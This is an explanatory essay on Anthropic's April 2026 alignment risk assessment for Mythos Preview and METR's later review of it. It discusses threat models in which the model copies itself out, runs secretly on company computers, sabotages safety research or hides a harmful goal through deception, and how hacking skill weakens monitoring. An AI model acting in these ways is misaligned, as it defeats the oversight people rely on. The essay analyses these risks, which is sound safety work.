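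Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerns the loss-of-control claim. It covers the danger that Mythos Preview might act harmfully of its own accord, and leaves out deliberate misuse. It considers how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. The attempts it considers include the model copying itself out of the company, running secretly on Anthropic's own computers, and sabotaging safety research. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

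Hacking skill bears directly on the second part. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's ability in software and security makes it better at working around restrictions. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring and security processes. It thought these errors were tolerable for this model but would not be for much more capable ones.

The first part also depends, less obviously, on the model's limits. Anthropic argues that its earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide a consistent harmful goal through months of heavy use. Since nobody saw signs of such a goal, those models probably didn't have one, and a new model made in much the same way probably doesn't either. This argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker with each generation, because a model that could hide a goal would also show no signs of one. Anthropic partly accepts this, and gave the argument less weight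 for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was unusually large.

In October 2026 METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviewed a later version of the claim, in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their training or the company's safeguards. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

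If METR is right, better hacking ability increases the risk of losing control of models even if they become no more inclined to misbehave, because it removes one of the limits that the low estimate depended on. The review covers July's models. To reach the same conclusion about a much more capable model, Anthropic would need stronger evidence about what the model is trying to do, or safeguards that would work even if it were trying to cause harm.
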